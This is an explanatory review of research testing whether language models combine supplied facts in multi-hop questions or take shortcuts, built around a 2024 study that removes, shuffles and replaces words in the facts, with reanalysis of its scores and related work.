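# Does a language model combine the facts it is given, or only match their words?

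## What combining facts means, and how the main study tested it

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions that no single fact settles, by linking two or more facts through something they share. Researchers use such questions to test whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reason. They often put the necessary facts into the prompt, so that a model needs no prior knowledge of the subject, and models often answer correctly. But a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model combined the facts or found an easier way to reach it, and most two-fact questions can be answered in several easier ways.

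In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) used this question as a worked example in their prompts: "Who was president of the United States in the year that Citibank was founded?" The example came with two supplied facts, which are sentences in the prompt that the model may use. Fact 1 dates Citibank's founding to 1812. Fact 2 reads "The President of the United States in 1812 was James Madison."

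The two facts share the year 1812. Neither gives the answer alone, because fact 1 names no president and fact 2 doesn't mention Citibank. A person, thing or idea that connects two facts by appearing in both is called a bridge. Composing the facts means using fact 1 to find the bridge, then using the bridge to find the answer in fact 2. Mehrafarin and colleagues write the pattern as A → B, B → C ⇒ A → C, where A is Citibank, B is 1812 and C is James Madison.

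They call this transitive reasoning, which is slightly loose. In logic, a relation is transitive when it carries over to itself. For example, if Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat. The two arrows in the Citibank question stand for different relations, one between a bank and a year and one between a year and a president. Khot, Clark and colleagues (2020) make this point explicitly in *QASC*, a set of science questions that the study also uses. In their standard example, differential heating of air produces wind, and wind is used for producing electricity, so differential heating of air can be harnessed for electricity production. "Produces" and "used for" combine into "harnessed for", and the question mentions neither of the first two. They closely analysed 39 questions and found 25 different rules for combining relations. Someone who reasons fully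 has to find the bridge and also know that the two relations combine in the way the question needs, but most tests on language models only measure whether the model finds the bridge.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is any way of reaching the right answer without combining the facts. The Citibank question has at least three, and making it multiple-choice adds another.

The model may remember the answer. Its training text may well contain a sentence that mentions Citibank's founding and President Madison together, in which case there was never anything to join. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, raise the same worry about a question on who was president when the Second World War began, since plenty of single sentences describe Roosevelt as president at the start of the war. The usual check is a closed-book test, which asks the question with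 no facts supplied. Partial memory is harder to rule out. A model that remembers 1812 as the year of Citibank's founding needs only fact 2. It does then join two facts, but one of them comes from its training and the supplied one goes unused. (Whether models can join two remembered facts with none supplied is a different question, the subject of *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*.)

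A model can also pick the only phrase of the right type. "Who" asks for a person, and the two facts name exactly one person. If the question began with "when", a model could scan the facts for a date. This shortcut is common. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, studied HotpotQA, a widely used set of questions in which each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to use the reserve to identify the animal, the bonobo, and then find its old name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can ignore the reserve. Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions of this type, called bridge questions, by hand. They found that 35 could be answered in one step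 because the irrelevant paragraphs were too weak as distractors, mostly because they contained nothing else of the right type. Only 27 needed both steps. They also kept just five words of each question, starting from the question word, and gave these to a model that read each paragraph separately. Its score fell only from 67 to 52 out of 100.

The model may also match the question to the one sentence that contains the answer. The words "president of the United States" occur in both the Citibank question and fact 2. A model can easily combine two shortcuts by selecting the sentence most like the question and then returning the name in it, which gives "James Madison" without using fact 1. A related weakness is that some questions set two conditions when one would be enough. Min and colleagues cite a question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures that adds that he became known as the father of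 modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so the added detail isn't needed to identify him. They put 26 of their 100 questions in this class.

Multiple-choice questions also let a model choose an answer by matching an option's words to a supplied fact. If the Citibank question offered eight presidents, Madison would be the only one named in the facts. The wind question, from a real dataset, has the same weakness. Its options include "electricity production", "erosion prevention", "transfer of electrons" and "reduce acidity of food", and the supplied fact about wind contains the word "electricity". Sometimes a model can find the answer without the facts. Mavi and colleagues describe an experiment on two other question sets in which a program that saw only the options did almost as well as programs that read the text. QASC is better protected against guessing from the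 options alone. Khot and colleagues drew most of its wrong options from the right answers to other questions, and a program that chose the option least like the others scored 18 to 22 percent, against 12.5 percent for blind guessing among eight. Borrowing answers this way does not stop a model from matching an option to a supplied fact, and may make that easier, because an answer to an unrelated question is unlikely to share words with the facts.

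### One match or a chain of matches

Composing can itself consist of matching words twice, so calling everything in that list word matching doesn't distinguish it from composing. "Citibank" in the question matches "Citibank" in fact 1, which gives 1812. Then "1812" matches "1812" in fact 2, which gives James Madison. This procedure doesn't require knowing what a bank or a president is.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study a formal version of this procedure called k-hop induction heads. The first hop starts at the last symbol in a string, goes back to that symbol's most recent earlier occurrence, and moves one place to the right. Each later hop does the same from the symbol the previous hop reached, for k hops in total. In the string "1812, Madison, Citibank, 1812, Citibank", one hop from the final "Citibank" leads to "1812"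 and two hops lead to "Madison". Every hop runs backwards through the string, so fact 2 has to come before fact 1. Longer chains provably require more of a network. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text in successive layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a single-layer network with k attention heads cannot solve the task for k + 1 hops.

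A trained network can learn exactly this double match. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small three-layer transformer on strings that each held five unrelated chains of the form A → B, B → C. Each string ended with the A of one chain, and the network had to produce that chain's C. They found that the trained network's first layer attached to each symbol a copy of the one before it, so that B carried a copy of A, and C a copy of B. The second layer matched the final A to the B that carried its copy, and the third matched that B to its C in the same way. With this mechanism, the network answered almost perfectly.

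Earlier in training, the same network had learned to tell the Cs from the Bs, but it picked one of the five Cs at random. This is the "right type" shortcut. It is right one time in five when the string contains five chains, and it would be right every time with a single chain. Mehrafarin and colleagues supplied each test question with only its own two facts, so a model that always picks the phrase at the end of the chain gets the same score on the unaltered questions as a model that follows the chain. Any evidence of whether a model follows the chain has to come from altering the facts and measuring how the score changes.

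The test therefore has to distinguish a single match from a chain of matches. Mehrafarin and colleagues set a somewhat higher standard for reasoning. They hold that it has to start from the structured meaning of the question and the facts, so a model that reasons should do much worse when the sentences lose their grammar. A model that goes from "Citibank" to "1812" to "Madison" combines the facts in the sense defined here but might still not meet that standard. This difference affects how to interpret the results for scrambled facts.

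### The questions

The study uses two question sets. QASC, from the Allen Institute for AI, holds 9,980 elementary and middle-school science questions, each with eight options and two annotated facts. Khot and colleagues gave crowd workers a seed fact from a list of 928 and had them search a collection of 17 million sentences for a second fact that could be combined with it. The workers then wrote the combined statement and turned it into a question. Automated checks ensured that the statement left out at least one idea linking the two facts, and that the question left it out too. But when Khot and colleagues reviewed 50 finished questions, 7 needed only one fact and 4 used neither annotated fact. If the sample is typical, about a fifth of QASC does not test whether a model combines two facts.

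Mehrafarin and colleagues used QASC's 926 development questions, which are kept separate from the training questions. They could not use the test questions because those come without the facts.

Their other set is Bamboogle, 125 questions that a popular search engine failed to answer correctly. It has no answer options, so a model cannot simply match a fact to an option. It also comes without facts, so Mehrafarin and colleagues used Wikipedia to split each question into two facts. They dropped the questions they could not find there, which left 112. One of the researchers checked that every pair of facts followed the A → B, B → C pattern. Flan-T5, one of the two models in the study, was trained before Bamboogle came out, so it cannot have seen the questions. LLaMA 2, the other model, dates from 2023 and could have seen them, so for that model the study has to rely on the closed-book test.

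The researchers left out a third candidate dataset, StrategyQA, because the models answered more than half of its questions correctly without being given any facts. This reason is weaker than it seems, because the questions are yes-or-no and random guessing would get about half of them right.

### The models and the prompt

The study tested LLaMA 2 chat, a model from Meta, in two sizes, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It also tested Flan-T5 XXL, from Google, which has 11 billion. Both models were trained to follow instructions. Flan-T5's instruction training included QASC itself, which affects how all its QASC results should be read. That training did not include the 926 questions. It also did not include other QASC questions built on their seed facts, because Khot and colleagues kept questions with the same seed fact in the same portion of the dataset.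 But it did include thousands of questions of exactly this kind. The contents of LLaMA 2's instruction training are not public.

Mehrafarin and colleagues suggest that such practice may make Flan-T5 more robust in some of their tests, but they leave the idea for later work. The comparison is not enough to show whether they are right, because the two models also differ in architecture and in the rest of their training data, and any of these differences could be responsible.

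Every prompt opened with an instruction to follow the demonstrations. Three worked examples came next, each with a question, its options if it had any, two facts, a deduction beginning with "Therefore", and the answer. Then came the test question with its facts, and the model had to write the deduction and the answer. In this main version, the model therefore produced a one-line chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning written out before the answer, after three examples of how to combine two facts. A second version supplied the facts but showed no deductions.

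Many earlier studies had changed the worked examples. Mehrafarin and colleagues left those intact and scrambled, deleted or replaced words only in the facts of the test question. One sample question from their prompts asks what is described in terms of temperature and water in the air, and the answer is climate. The first four rows below show what happens to fact 1 of that question. The last row comes from a question about David Dinkins, the first African American mayor of New York City.

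| Alteration | The fact as the model receives it | Used on |
|---|---|---|
| None | Climate is generally described in terms of temperature and moisture. | both sets |
| Word shuffling: the words of each fact in random order | generally described is temperature in terms of climate moisture and. | both sets |
| Deleting linking words, here those shared with the question | Climate generally moisture. | both sets |
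| Deleting the answer's words | is generally described in terms of temperature and moisture. | QASC |
| Nonsense substitution: made-up strings for names and dates | The first African American mayor of New York City was ddaiv nkisdni. | Bamboogle |

Mehrafarin and colleagues say the answer is generally in fact 2, but in this sample it is in fact 1. Exceptions like this could affect results that depend on which fact the model saw.

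The study also removed both facts in the closed-book test and one fact at a time in the single-fact test. In both tests, the worked examples lost the same facts and their deductions. The fair comparison for a single-fact score is therefore the version with both facts and no deductions, since the main version adds both the missing fact and the deductions. The study never changed the order of the facts or added competing ones. Its questions also share a single logical form, a limit that Mehrafarin and colleagues point out.

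### Scoring

For QASC, the score is the percentage of questions on which the model chose the right option, by exact match. Bamboogle has no options, and the study scored it with ROUGE-1, which counts the words the model's answer shares with the correct one, regardless of order. It used ROUGE-1 because models wrote "30 April 1789" for "April 30, 1789", or gave only the year of a full date, and an exact match would have counted both as wrong.

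Bamboogle answers earn partial credit for matching words, so a score of 74 does not mean that 74 percent of the answers were right. For example, answering "James Monroe" when the correct answer is "James Madison" earns half the marks because one of the two words matches. A name with its parts swapped earns full marks, which is a drawback in a study that scrambles words. Mehrafarin and colleagues acknowledge the scoring problem for one of their conditions, where the answers looked worse when read by hand than the score suggested.

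Chance could also affect the results. The study ran the models with some randomness in their choice of words (a temperature of 0.7), so they did not always give their most probable answer, and it shuffled the facts at random. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried several random seeds, the starting numbers that fix such choices, and found no inconsistencies. They then ran everything with one seed, so each shuffled fact was only one of many possible scrambles, and reported one score per condition, with no measure of spread.

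If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Bamboogle has 112 questions, but three served as worked examples and did not count, so n is about 110. LLaMA 2 13B scored 74 percent on Bamboogle with its facts unaltered, which gives a margin of 8 points either way. For a score of 90 percent on the 926 QASC questions, the margin is 2 points.

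The 8-point figure for ROUGE-1 is an upper limit for that kind of error, because ROUGE-1 gives partial marks, which vary less than all-or-nothing marks with the same average. The QASC figure is too small, because the 926 questions rest on only 103 seed facts, about nine questions to each, and results on questions that share a fact will tend to be similar.

If two conditions were tested on separate sets of questions, the gap between their scores would need to be about 12 points on Bamboogle, or about 3 on QASC, to be unlikely by chance alone. Both conditions use the same questions, which usually reduces the gap needed, but calculating by how much requires each question's result in both conditions, and the paper reports only totals. A gap of four or five points on Bamboogle is best read as no clear difference.

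### The age of the models

Flan-T5 dates from 2022 and LLaMA 2 from 2023. Both are small and weak compared with the models of late 2026, so their scores can't be used to predict how a current model would respond to the same prompts. No one appears to have published a rerun of the study on models from 2025 or 2026, although Mehrafarin and colleagues released their code and data and a rerun would be inexpensive.

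Newer experiments test parts of the same question. In the one closest to the 2024 study, *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families two stated relationships among three people or things, asked about relationships that followed from them, and repeated the test with made-up names. *CRiT-QA* (2026) pairs altered facts with rival chains, which are additional facts of the same form that lead to a different answer. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) scrambles the words in a model's written-out reasoning but leaves the question unchanged. These experiments all use different tasks, prompts and scoring from the 2024 study, so their scores cannot be compared directly with those of LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5.

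## Checking that the question needs both facts

Before altering any words in the facts, a tester has to find out whether the questions need both of them. The tester asks each question four times: with no facts, with fact 1 alone, with fact 2 alone and with both. If the model does about as well in any of the first three conditions as it does with both facts, it can reach its score without combining them.

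Mehrafarin and colleagues ran all four conditions and a fifth, the main version of their prompt, which adds the written deduction. The QASC figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the Bamboogle figures are ROUGE-1 scores.

| Supplied facts | QASC: LLaMA 2 13B | QASC: LLaMA 2 7B | QASC: Flan-T5 | Bamboogle: LLaMA 2 13B | Bamboogle: Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 43 | 79 | 6 | 22 |
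| Fact 1 only | 71 | 46 | 94 | 28 | 37 |
| Fact 2 only | 60 | 44 | 95 | 10 | 95 |
| Both | 77 | 56 | 99 | 56 | 94 |
| Both, with a written deduction | 90 | 74 | 97 | 74 | 96 |

### QASC mostly fails the check

LLaMA 2 13B answered 55 percent of the QASC questions correctly with no facts, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Its score rose to 71 percent with fact 1, and adding fact 2 raised it only 6 points more. The 7B model scored 10 points higher with both facts than with its best single fact. Flan-T5 scored 94 or 95 percent with either fact alone, so having both could hardly improve its score. The gains from having both facts are probably too large to be chance on 926 questions, so the pair seems to help a little, but each model can get most of its score without them.

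The climate question from the study's prompts shows how one fact can be enough. Fact 1 links climate to temperature and moisture, and the question has "water in the air" instead of "moisture". Fact 2 is that clouds are made of moisture, which comes from evaporating water. Strictly, the reader needs fact 2 to connect moisture with water, but anyone who already knows what moisture is can answer from fact 1 alone.

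Khot and colleagues had some evidence that a single sentence was not enough to answer their questions. A simple search program, which chose the option with the best-matching sentence in a large collection, answered only 32 percent of their validated questions correctly. But the score was low partly because the workers had to write questions that either this program or a second one got wrong, and they earned a bonus when both did. The score is also weak evidence about a model like Flan-T5, which has broad general knowledge and was trained on QASC.

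### On Bamboogle, the two models part ways

Flan-T5 scored 95 on Bamboogle with fact 2 alone and 94 with both facts, so its high score with both can't show that it combines them. It might still use both facts when it has them, even if it could answer with only one.

The study's question about David Dinkins shows why fact 2 gives the answer away. It asks for the first African American mayor of the country's largest city by population. Fact 1 identifies that city as New York, and fact 2 names Dinkins as New York's first African American mayor. Without fact 1, a reader can still pick Dinkins, because he is the only first African American mayor the prompt names. If the prompt also named another city's first African American mayor, the model would need to know which city the question meant. Tests with competing facts are based on this idea.

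A model might also remember that New York is the largest American city and join that to fact 2. Flan-T5's closed-book score of 22 doesn't rule this out, because it covers whole questions and a model can know the first half of one without knowing the second. Asking for the bridge without supplying any facts would separate the two explanations, but the study didn't do this. Either way, Flan-T5 didn't need the supplied fact 1. The same caution applies to its steady score when nonsense replaces the names.

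LLaMA 2 13B needs both facts. It scored 56 with the pair, 28 with fact 1 alone, and 10 with fact 2 alone. Fact 1 does not usually contain the answer, but it probably supplies the bridge, and the model remembers the rest. Once the model has read that the city is New York, it only has to recall who the mayor was.

LLaMA 2's score of 10 is harder to explain, because Fact 2 generally contains the answer and Flan-T5 found it easily. Mehrafarin and colleagues say only that LLaMA 2 is worse at identifying the answer there. It may also have declined to answer because Fact 2 alone doesn't establish that New York is the city in question, which would be reasonable. Or it may have answered in long sentences, which lower the score under the usual form of ROUGE-1. The totals don't show which explanation is right, but reading a few dozen of the answers probably would.

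A model can score much lower when it declines to answer than when it guesses. In a closed-book test on HotpotQA questions in *From Crawled to Published* (2025), the model got none right under the ordinary prompt and 67 percent right when asked for its best guess. To find out whether the answer is available without both facts, a tester should therefore require a guess in every condition. Whether the model notices that a fact is missing is also worth measuring, but in a separate run that allows "not enough information" as an answer.

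### What the written deduction adds

Including the deduction raised LLaMA 2 13B's score by 13 points on QASC and 18 on Bamboogle, and the 7B model's score by 18 on QASC. Flan-T5's score fell by 2 points on one dataset and rose by 2 on the other. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that models not trained on this kind of question do better when the examples include deductions.

The deductions in the worked examples don't contain the bridge. The one for the Citibank question reads "The President of the United States was James Madison when Citibank was founded." It leaves out the year 1812, which connects the two facts. QASC's deductions leave out a linking idea by design. When LLaMA 2 imitates these examples, it gives the answer by the end of its deduction, and the answer line only repeats it. If it joins the facts, it does so without writing the bridge down.

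The scores may have risen because the examples taught LLaMA 2 to take its answer from the facts instead of from memory. Writing a sentence in the facts' own words may also make the right phrase or option easier to pick out. Or the model may really combine facts better when it writes out a deduction first. The study can't separate these explanations, because it changed the examples and the model's own output together. One useful control would keep the deductions in the examples but make the model answer without writing one. Another would replace the model's deduction with one that leads to a different answer, and see whether the final answer changes. If it did, the answer would depend on the deduction, though the model could still have copied the deduction from fact 2.

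The same problem arises with the much longer reasoning that current models write. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several experiments on such reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. A group from Northeastern University and Berkeley estimated that 30 to 60 percent of the steps written by leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. The remaining steps had more than a minimal effect, so the estimate does not justify ignoring written reasoning altogether.

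The researchers quoted in the essay accept that such findings, especially those from smaller open models, may not hold for the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes the results of one well-known critique, from Apple, to a training quirk that he says is absent from GPT-5.5 onwards. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. For a two-fact question, a written step that names the right bridge is decent evidence that the model can find it. To show that the answer depends on that step, researchers need to change the step and see whether the answer changes too.

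### Earlier work on single-passage shortcuts

Two groups found in 2019 that single passages were enough to answer many multi-hop questions. Min and colleagues built a single-paragraph program on BERT, an early language model. It could not connect two paragraphs, but it scored 67 on HotpotQA, close to the best published system's 70. They also gave people the single-fact test, using 200 bridge questions. Graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82 without the paragraph that supplied the bridge. Doing well with fact 2 alone is no sign of a defect in the model, since people also do it when the question doesn't require both facts.

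Some questions did need both facts. To tell whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, a reader needs both birth dates, and the single-paragraph program did little better than chance on comparisons like this.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, had programs score each sentence on its own and try to pick one that contained the answer. The better program succeeded on 57 percent of questions in HotpotQA and 66 percent in WikiHop, a multiple-choice set. Random picks succeeded on 5 to 7 percent. One HotpotQA question asks in what city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A reader is meant to link the family to the Oberoi Group, and then the group to Delhi. But the sentence about Delhi also contains "hotel company" and "head office", so a program can find it without the first step. Picking the right sentence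 is easier than giving the answer, so these percentages are a rough guide to how many questions need only one step.

Chen and Durrett also tested a program that was given only the question and the options. It scored 60 percent on WikiHop, while published systems that read the documents scored between 56 and 65. When they turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, the same kind of program scored 68 percent without the text. The best program trained on that version scored 70 with the text. They drew the wrong options at random, which probably made those options easy to rule out. Still, a multiple-choice set like QASC needs the no-facts condition even if nobody suspects that the model has memorised the answers.

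These experiments showed that a program could avoid combining facts. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) wanted to know how much of its score a given model could get that way. They defined disconnected reasoning as using the necessary facts without any fact affecting how another is chosen or used. In their example, a model has to name the country that became independent in the year the Cold War began. It should find the year, 1947, and use it to pick out India. But if the text mentions only one country gaining independence, the model can answer India without looking at the Cold War.

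Their probe removes each necessary fact in turn, leaves the rest of the text in place, and keeps whichever of the two answers the model gives with more confidence. Let bᵢ be the model's score on question i with the full text, and dᵢ the score of the answer kept from the two reduced texts. Then

disconnected score = average of min(bᵢ, dᵢ)

and the remainder of the full score is the part that required connecting the facts. For XLNet, a large language model of the time, the full score on HotpotQA was 71.9 and the remainder only 17.5. With more than two facts, the probe tries every way of dividing them into two groups, which makes three divisions for three facts and seven for four.

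This is a stricter test than comparing averages, because some questions may be answerable from fact 1 and others from fact 2. A model that scored 50 with each fact alone could be answering every question from one fact or the other. Mehrafarin and colleagues report only totals, but these set a limit for LLaMA 2 13B on Bamboogle. If the model never answered the same question correctly in two of the reduced conditions, its combined score across all three would be 6 + 28 + 10 = 44, and any overlap would lower it. It scored 56 with both facts, so at least 12 points depended on having them together. The true figure is probably nearer 28, the gap to its best single condition, because the model can usually still answer a question it knows from memory when a fact is added. On a set this small, 12 points is only just outside what chance could produce. On QASC the same sum exceeds 100 for every model,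 so it sets no limit.

### Answering from memory

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built a question set to block these shortcuts. They joined pairs of single-fact questions. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" They then removed the name that links the two from the second question, leaving "Who succeeded ___?", and kept it only if trained programs did badly on it even when given the text. Only 26.5 percent of the second questions passed. The programs also had to do badly on the first question without the text.

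This worked well against the programs of 2021. On MuSiQue, a program given only one paragraph scored 32 out of 100, compared with 65 on HotpotQA, and a program given only the question scored 4.6. These scores, like the next ones, measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. But the researchers ran the no-text check only on the first question of each pair, and with programs that stored far fewer facts than a modern language model.

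*Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) repeated the closed-book test with newer models on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 21.7 for shared words and 13.1 percent for exact match, and GPT-5 scored 37.6 and 25.0 percent. GPT-5's shared-word score, with no documents, was higher than that of the 2021 program that had a paragraph to read. GPT-4o-mini did better on HotpotQA, with 39.7 for shared words and 29.4 percent for exact match. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026, which probably remember more.

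Kim and colleagues also noticed that GPT-5 often supplied bridges that their system had never retrieved. A closed-book test on the whole question misses this kind of partial memory, so the tester should also ask each half separately.

Bamboogle also offers much less protection than it did against models answering from memory. The models tested in *AgentCoMa* (2025) answered 52 percent of Bamboogle's questions correctly on average, and over 80 percent of their failures occurred because they lacked one or both of the single facts. Even allowing for the different scoring, LLaMA 2's closed-book score of 6 doesn't indicate how a newer model would score.

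Letting a model reason before it answers can raise the closed-book score further. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extended MuSiQue questions to four steps, at least one of them mathematical, and asked them without documents. With four options to choose from, GPT-5.4's score rose from 49 to 71 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. Without options, its exact-match score rose only from 23 to 27 percent, so most of that success depended on having the options. Reasoning helped models connect facts they knew but could not replace missing ones. Averaged over several models, it added 22 points on questions where the model knew all four single facts and nothing where it got three of them wrong.

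An instruction to think step by step did not similarly help the older models. In Mehrafarin and colleagues' closed-book runs, it lowered LLaMA 2 13B's score from 55 to 46 on QASC and Flan-T5's from 22 to 6 on Bamboogle. The only rise, from 6 to 11 for LLaMA 2 on Bamboogle, is too small to mean much. Because the effect varies, a fair comparison needs the same reasoning setting in every condition. Testers can switch reasoning on and off in many recent models. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) does this with Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 to study how reasoning affects closed-book answers.

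Testers usually guard against answers from memory by dropping the questions that a model can answer without the text. For *RECON* (2026), a set of questions about long documents, three models attempted all 1,604 questions closed-book, and the researchers removed the 190 that at least two models got right. The prompt told the models to abstain unless they were confident, and abstentions counted as failures. Given how much the HotpotQA score rose when the model had to guess, this filter probably let through some questions that the models could have answered. *ChainCheck* (2026) filters MuSiQue similarly, using one reference model, and warns that this reduces answering from memory without eliminating it, and that questions which are hard for the reference model may not be hard for others. A tester should therefore rerun the closed-book and single-fact conditions on each new model, several times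 if its answers vary, and look separately at the questions that it gets right only with both facts.

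## Scrambling the words inside each fact

Mehrafarin and colleagues shuffled the words in each fact to test whether a model that answers correctly relies on what the facts state or only on the words they contain. They split the two supplied facts at the spaces and shuffled each one separately, so fact 1 still came before fact 2.

In the climate example, fact 1 becomes "generally described is temperature in terms of climate moisture and". Fact 2, about clouds and evaporating water, becomes "moisture are made clouds of and the moisture water evaporating is from the".

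By their standard, a model that reasons should do much worse when the words in each fact are shuffled, so a model that does about as well must be getting its answers some other way. This assumes that shuffling removes the meaning and that the model can't recover it. They tested only the second assumption.

### How far the scores fell

Mehrafarin and colleagues plot the QASC scores and describe the effect of shuffling as minimal. But QASC leaves little room for a large effect, because Flan-T5 scored 97 percent with the facts and 79 percent without any. If the shuffled facts had not helped at all, its score would have dropped by only about 18 points.

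Bamboogle is more informative, because the models knew few of its answers. These are ROUGE-1 scores:

| Model | No facts | Both facts shuffled | Both facts intact | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 6 | 63 | 74 | 84% |
| Flan-T5 | 22 | 77 | 96 | 74% |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other three:

share kept = (shuffled − no facts) / (intact − no facts)

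That is 57/68 (84 percent) for LLaMA 2 and 55/74 (74 percent) for Flan-T5. With about 110 questions, the difference between these percentages is too small to be meaningful. Part of the "gain" comes from the written deductions in the worked examples, which the no-facts runs also lacked.

Mehrafarin and colleagues call the impact minimal here as well. That fairly describes how much of the score remained, but Flan-T5's 19-point loss is not small. The marks it missed rose from 4 to 23 out of 100. LLaMA 2's 11-point loss is close to what chance could produce.

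Flan-T5's drop in score is weak evidence about whether it combines facts, because it had scored 95 with an intact fact 2 alone. It scored lower with both facts shuffled, so shuffling must have made the answer harder to get out of fact 2. One likely reason is that splitting at the spaces breaks up names. "James" and "Madison" can land at opposite ends of the sentence, and the model has to put them back together. On QASC, by contrast, it only has to pick a lettered option. Shuffling the words while keeping each name and date whole would show how much of the drop comes from breaking them up.

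LLaMA 2 13B scored 63 with both facts shuffled, but never above 28 with one intact fact. The one-fact runs had no deductions, but adding the 18 points that deductions added with both facts would bring its score to at most 46. So it probably used both shuffled facts, unless its low score with fact 2 alone came from declining to answer. Matching words from "Citibank" to "1812" to "James Madison" would explain this, because shuffling leaves the words for each step in the same fact.

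### Asking the models to restore the order

The models might restore the word order internally before answering. To test this, Mehrafarin and colleagues showed them three worked examples, then gave them shuffled facts with no question attached and asked for the original sentences. They reasoned that a model able to restore the order internally should also be able to do it on request. LLaMA 2 scored 10 percent and Flan-T5 21 percent, and the successes were short sentences such as "a stopwatch is used to measure time". The researchers concluded that the models can't restore sentences with complex syntax.

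A model may understand a fact and still score low on this task. In one worked example, the answer is "beads of water are formed by water vapor condensing", but the same nine words also make "beads of water are formed by condensing water vapor", which means the same thing. The climate fact could equally end in "moisture and temperature". If only the original order counted as correct, the test marked good paraphrases as failures.

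The question also gives the model clues about word order that the restoration test doesn't account for. The climate question contains the phrase "described in terms of temperature" in the right order, so a model that reads it alongside the shuffled fact already has part of the original sentence.

The models' errors are the strongest evidence for Mehrafarin and colleagues' conclusion. They report that the models' wrong word orders were often not close in meaning to the original, or used different words. A model that had captured the meaning should usually have stayed close to it. But they don't count these errors, and a count of how many answers kept the meaning would be stronger evidence than the two percentages.

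In a later, similar experiment, described in *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models to restore shuffled English. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) had already trained these models from scratch on scrambled text for *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. The models exactly restored about 23 percent of fully shuffled spoken sentences, which averaged about 12 words. Mohammadi and colleagues also scored how well grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, matched those in the originals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the restored sentences scored about 0.51 and the scrambled input 0.18. So the models recovered much more structure than the exact score suggests, though a sentence with half its relations wrong can easily mean something else. On written sentences of more than 40 words, they restored almost nothing,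 although their output was fluent.

Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, used fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean so that each item had only one correct order. They gave 12 models all 23 wrong orders of 3,543 expressions and asked for the right order and a one-line explanation of the meaning. When the models had to answer at once, none restored more than about 31 percent. Models often explained an expression well but got its order wrong. Letting them write a line of reasoning first raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20 to 62 percent and GPT-4o from 23 to 38. Fixed expressions are closer to vocabulary than to sentences, so these figures don't predict how well a model would restore a supplied fact. They do show that failing to restore the order at once is poor evidence that a model can't do it.

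### When the words alone fix the meaning

The assumption that shuffling removes the meaning is the weaker of the two. The words in "Citibank was founded in 1812" have only one sensible reading in any order, because a bank can be founded in a year but not the other way around. The same is true of the fact about President Madison, so a reader can still understand either sentence when its words are scrambled.

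In a sentence like "Ada taught Ben", only the word order shows who taught whom. Swapping the names gives an equally grammatical and plausible sentence with the opposite meaning. Linguists call such sentences reversible. In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) trained a model to restore shuffled Wikipedia sentences, then tested it on a thousand reversible sentences and a thousand non-reversible ones. It restored 94.8 percent of the non-reversible sentences, such as "Sam throws the rock", but only 50.6 percent of the reversible ones, such as "Sam beats John", which is about what it would get by choosing at random between the two sensible orders.

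They also put a number on how much of a sentence survives shuffling. If s is the sentence and t its shuffled form, the measure is

log₂ [ q(s | t) / p(s) ]

where p(s) is the probability a language model gives the sentence before seeing any of its words, and q(s | t) is the probability the restoring model gives it after seeing them in random order. A high value means that the words nearly determine the sentence. Chen and colleagues then looked at questions that RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had answered correctly. Its answers were more likely to stay the same after shuffling when this value was high. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval that just includes zero, and the effect differed between tasks. Judging whether a film review is positive hardly depended on order at all.

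This helps to explain some results that surprised researchers a few years earlier. In 2021, as Chen and colleagues recount, Sinha and colleagues scrambled the words in a sentence about males playing soccer and in the sentence "Some men are playing a sport". Models could still tell that the second followed from the first, because "males", "playing" and "soccer" are enough to show this in any order. Pham and colleagues found the same year that scrambling hurts performance on some tasks much more than on others.

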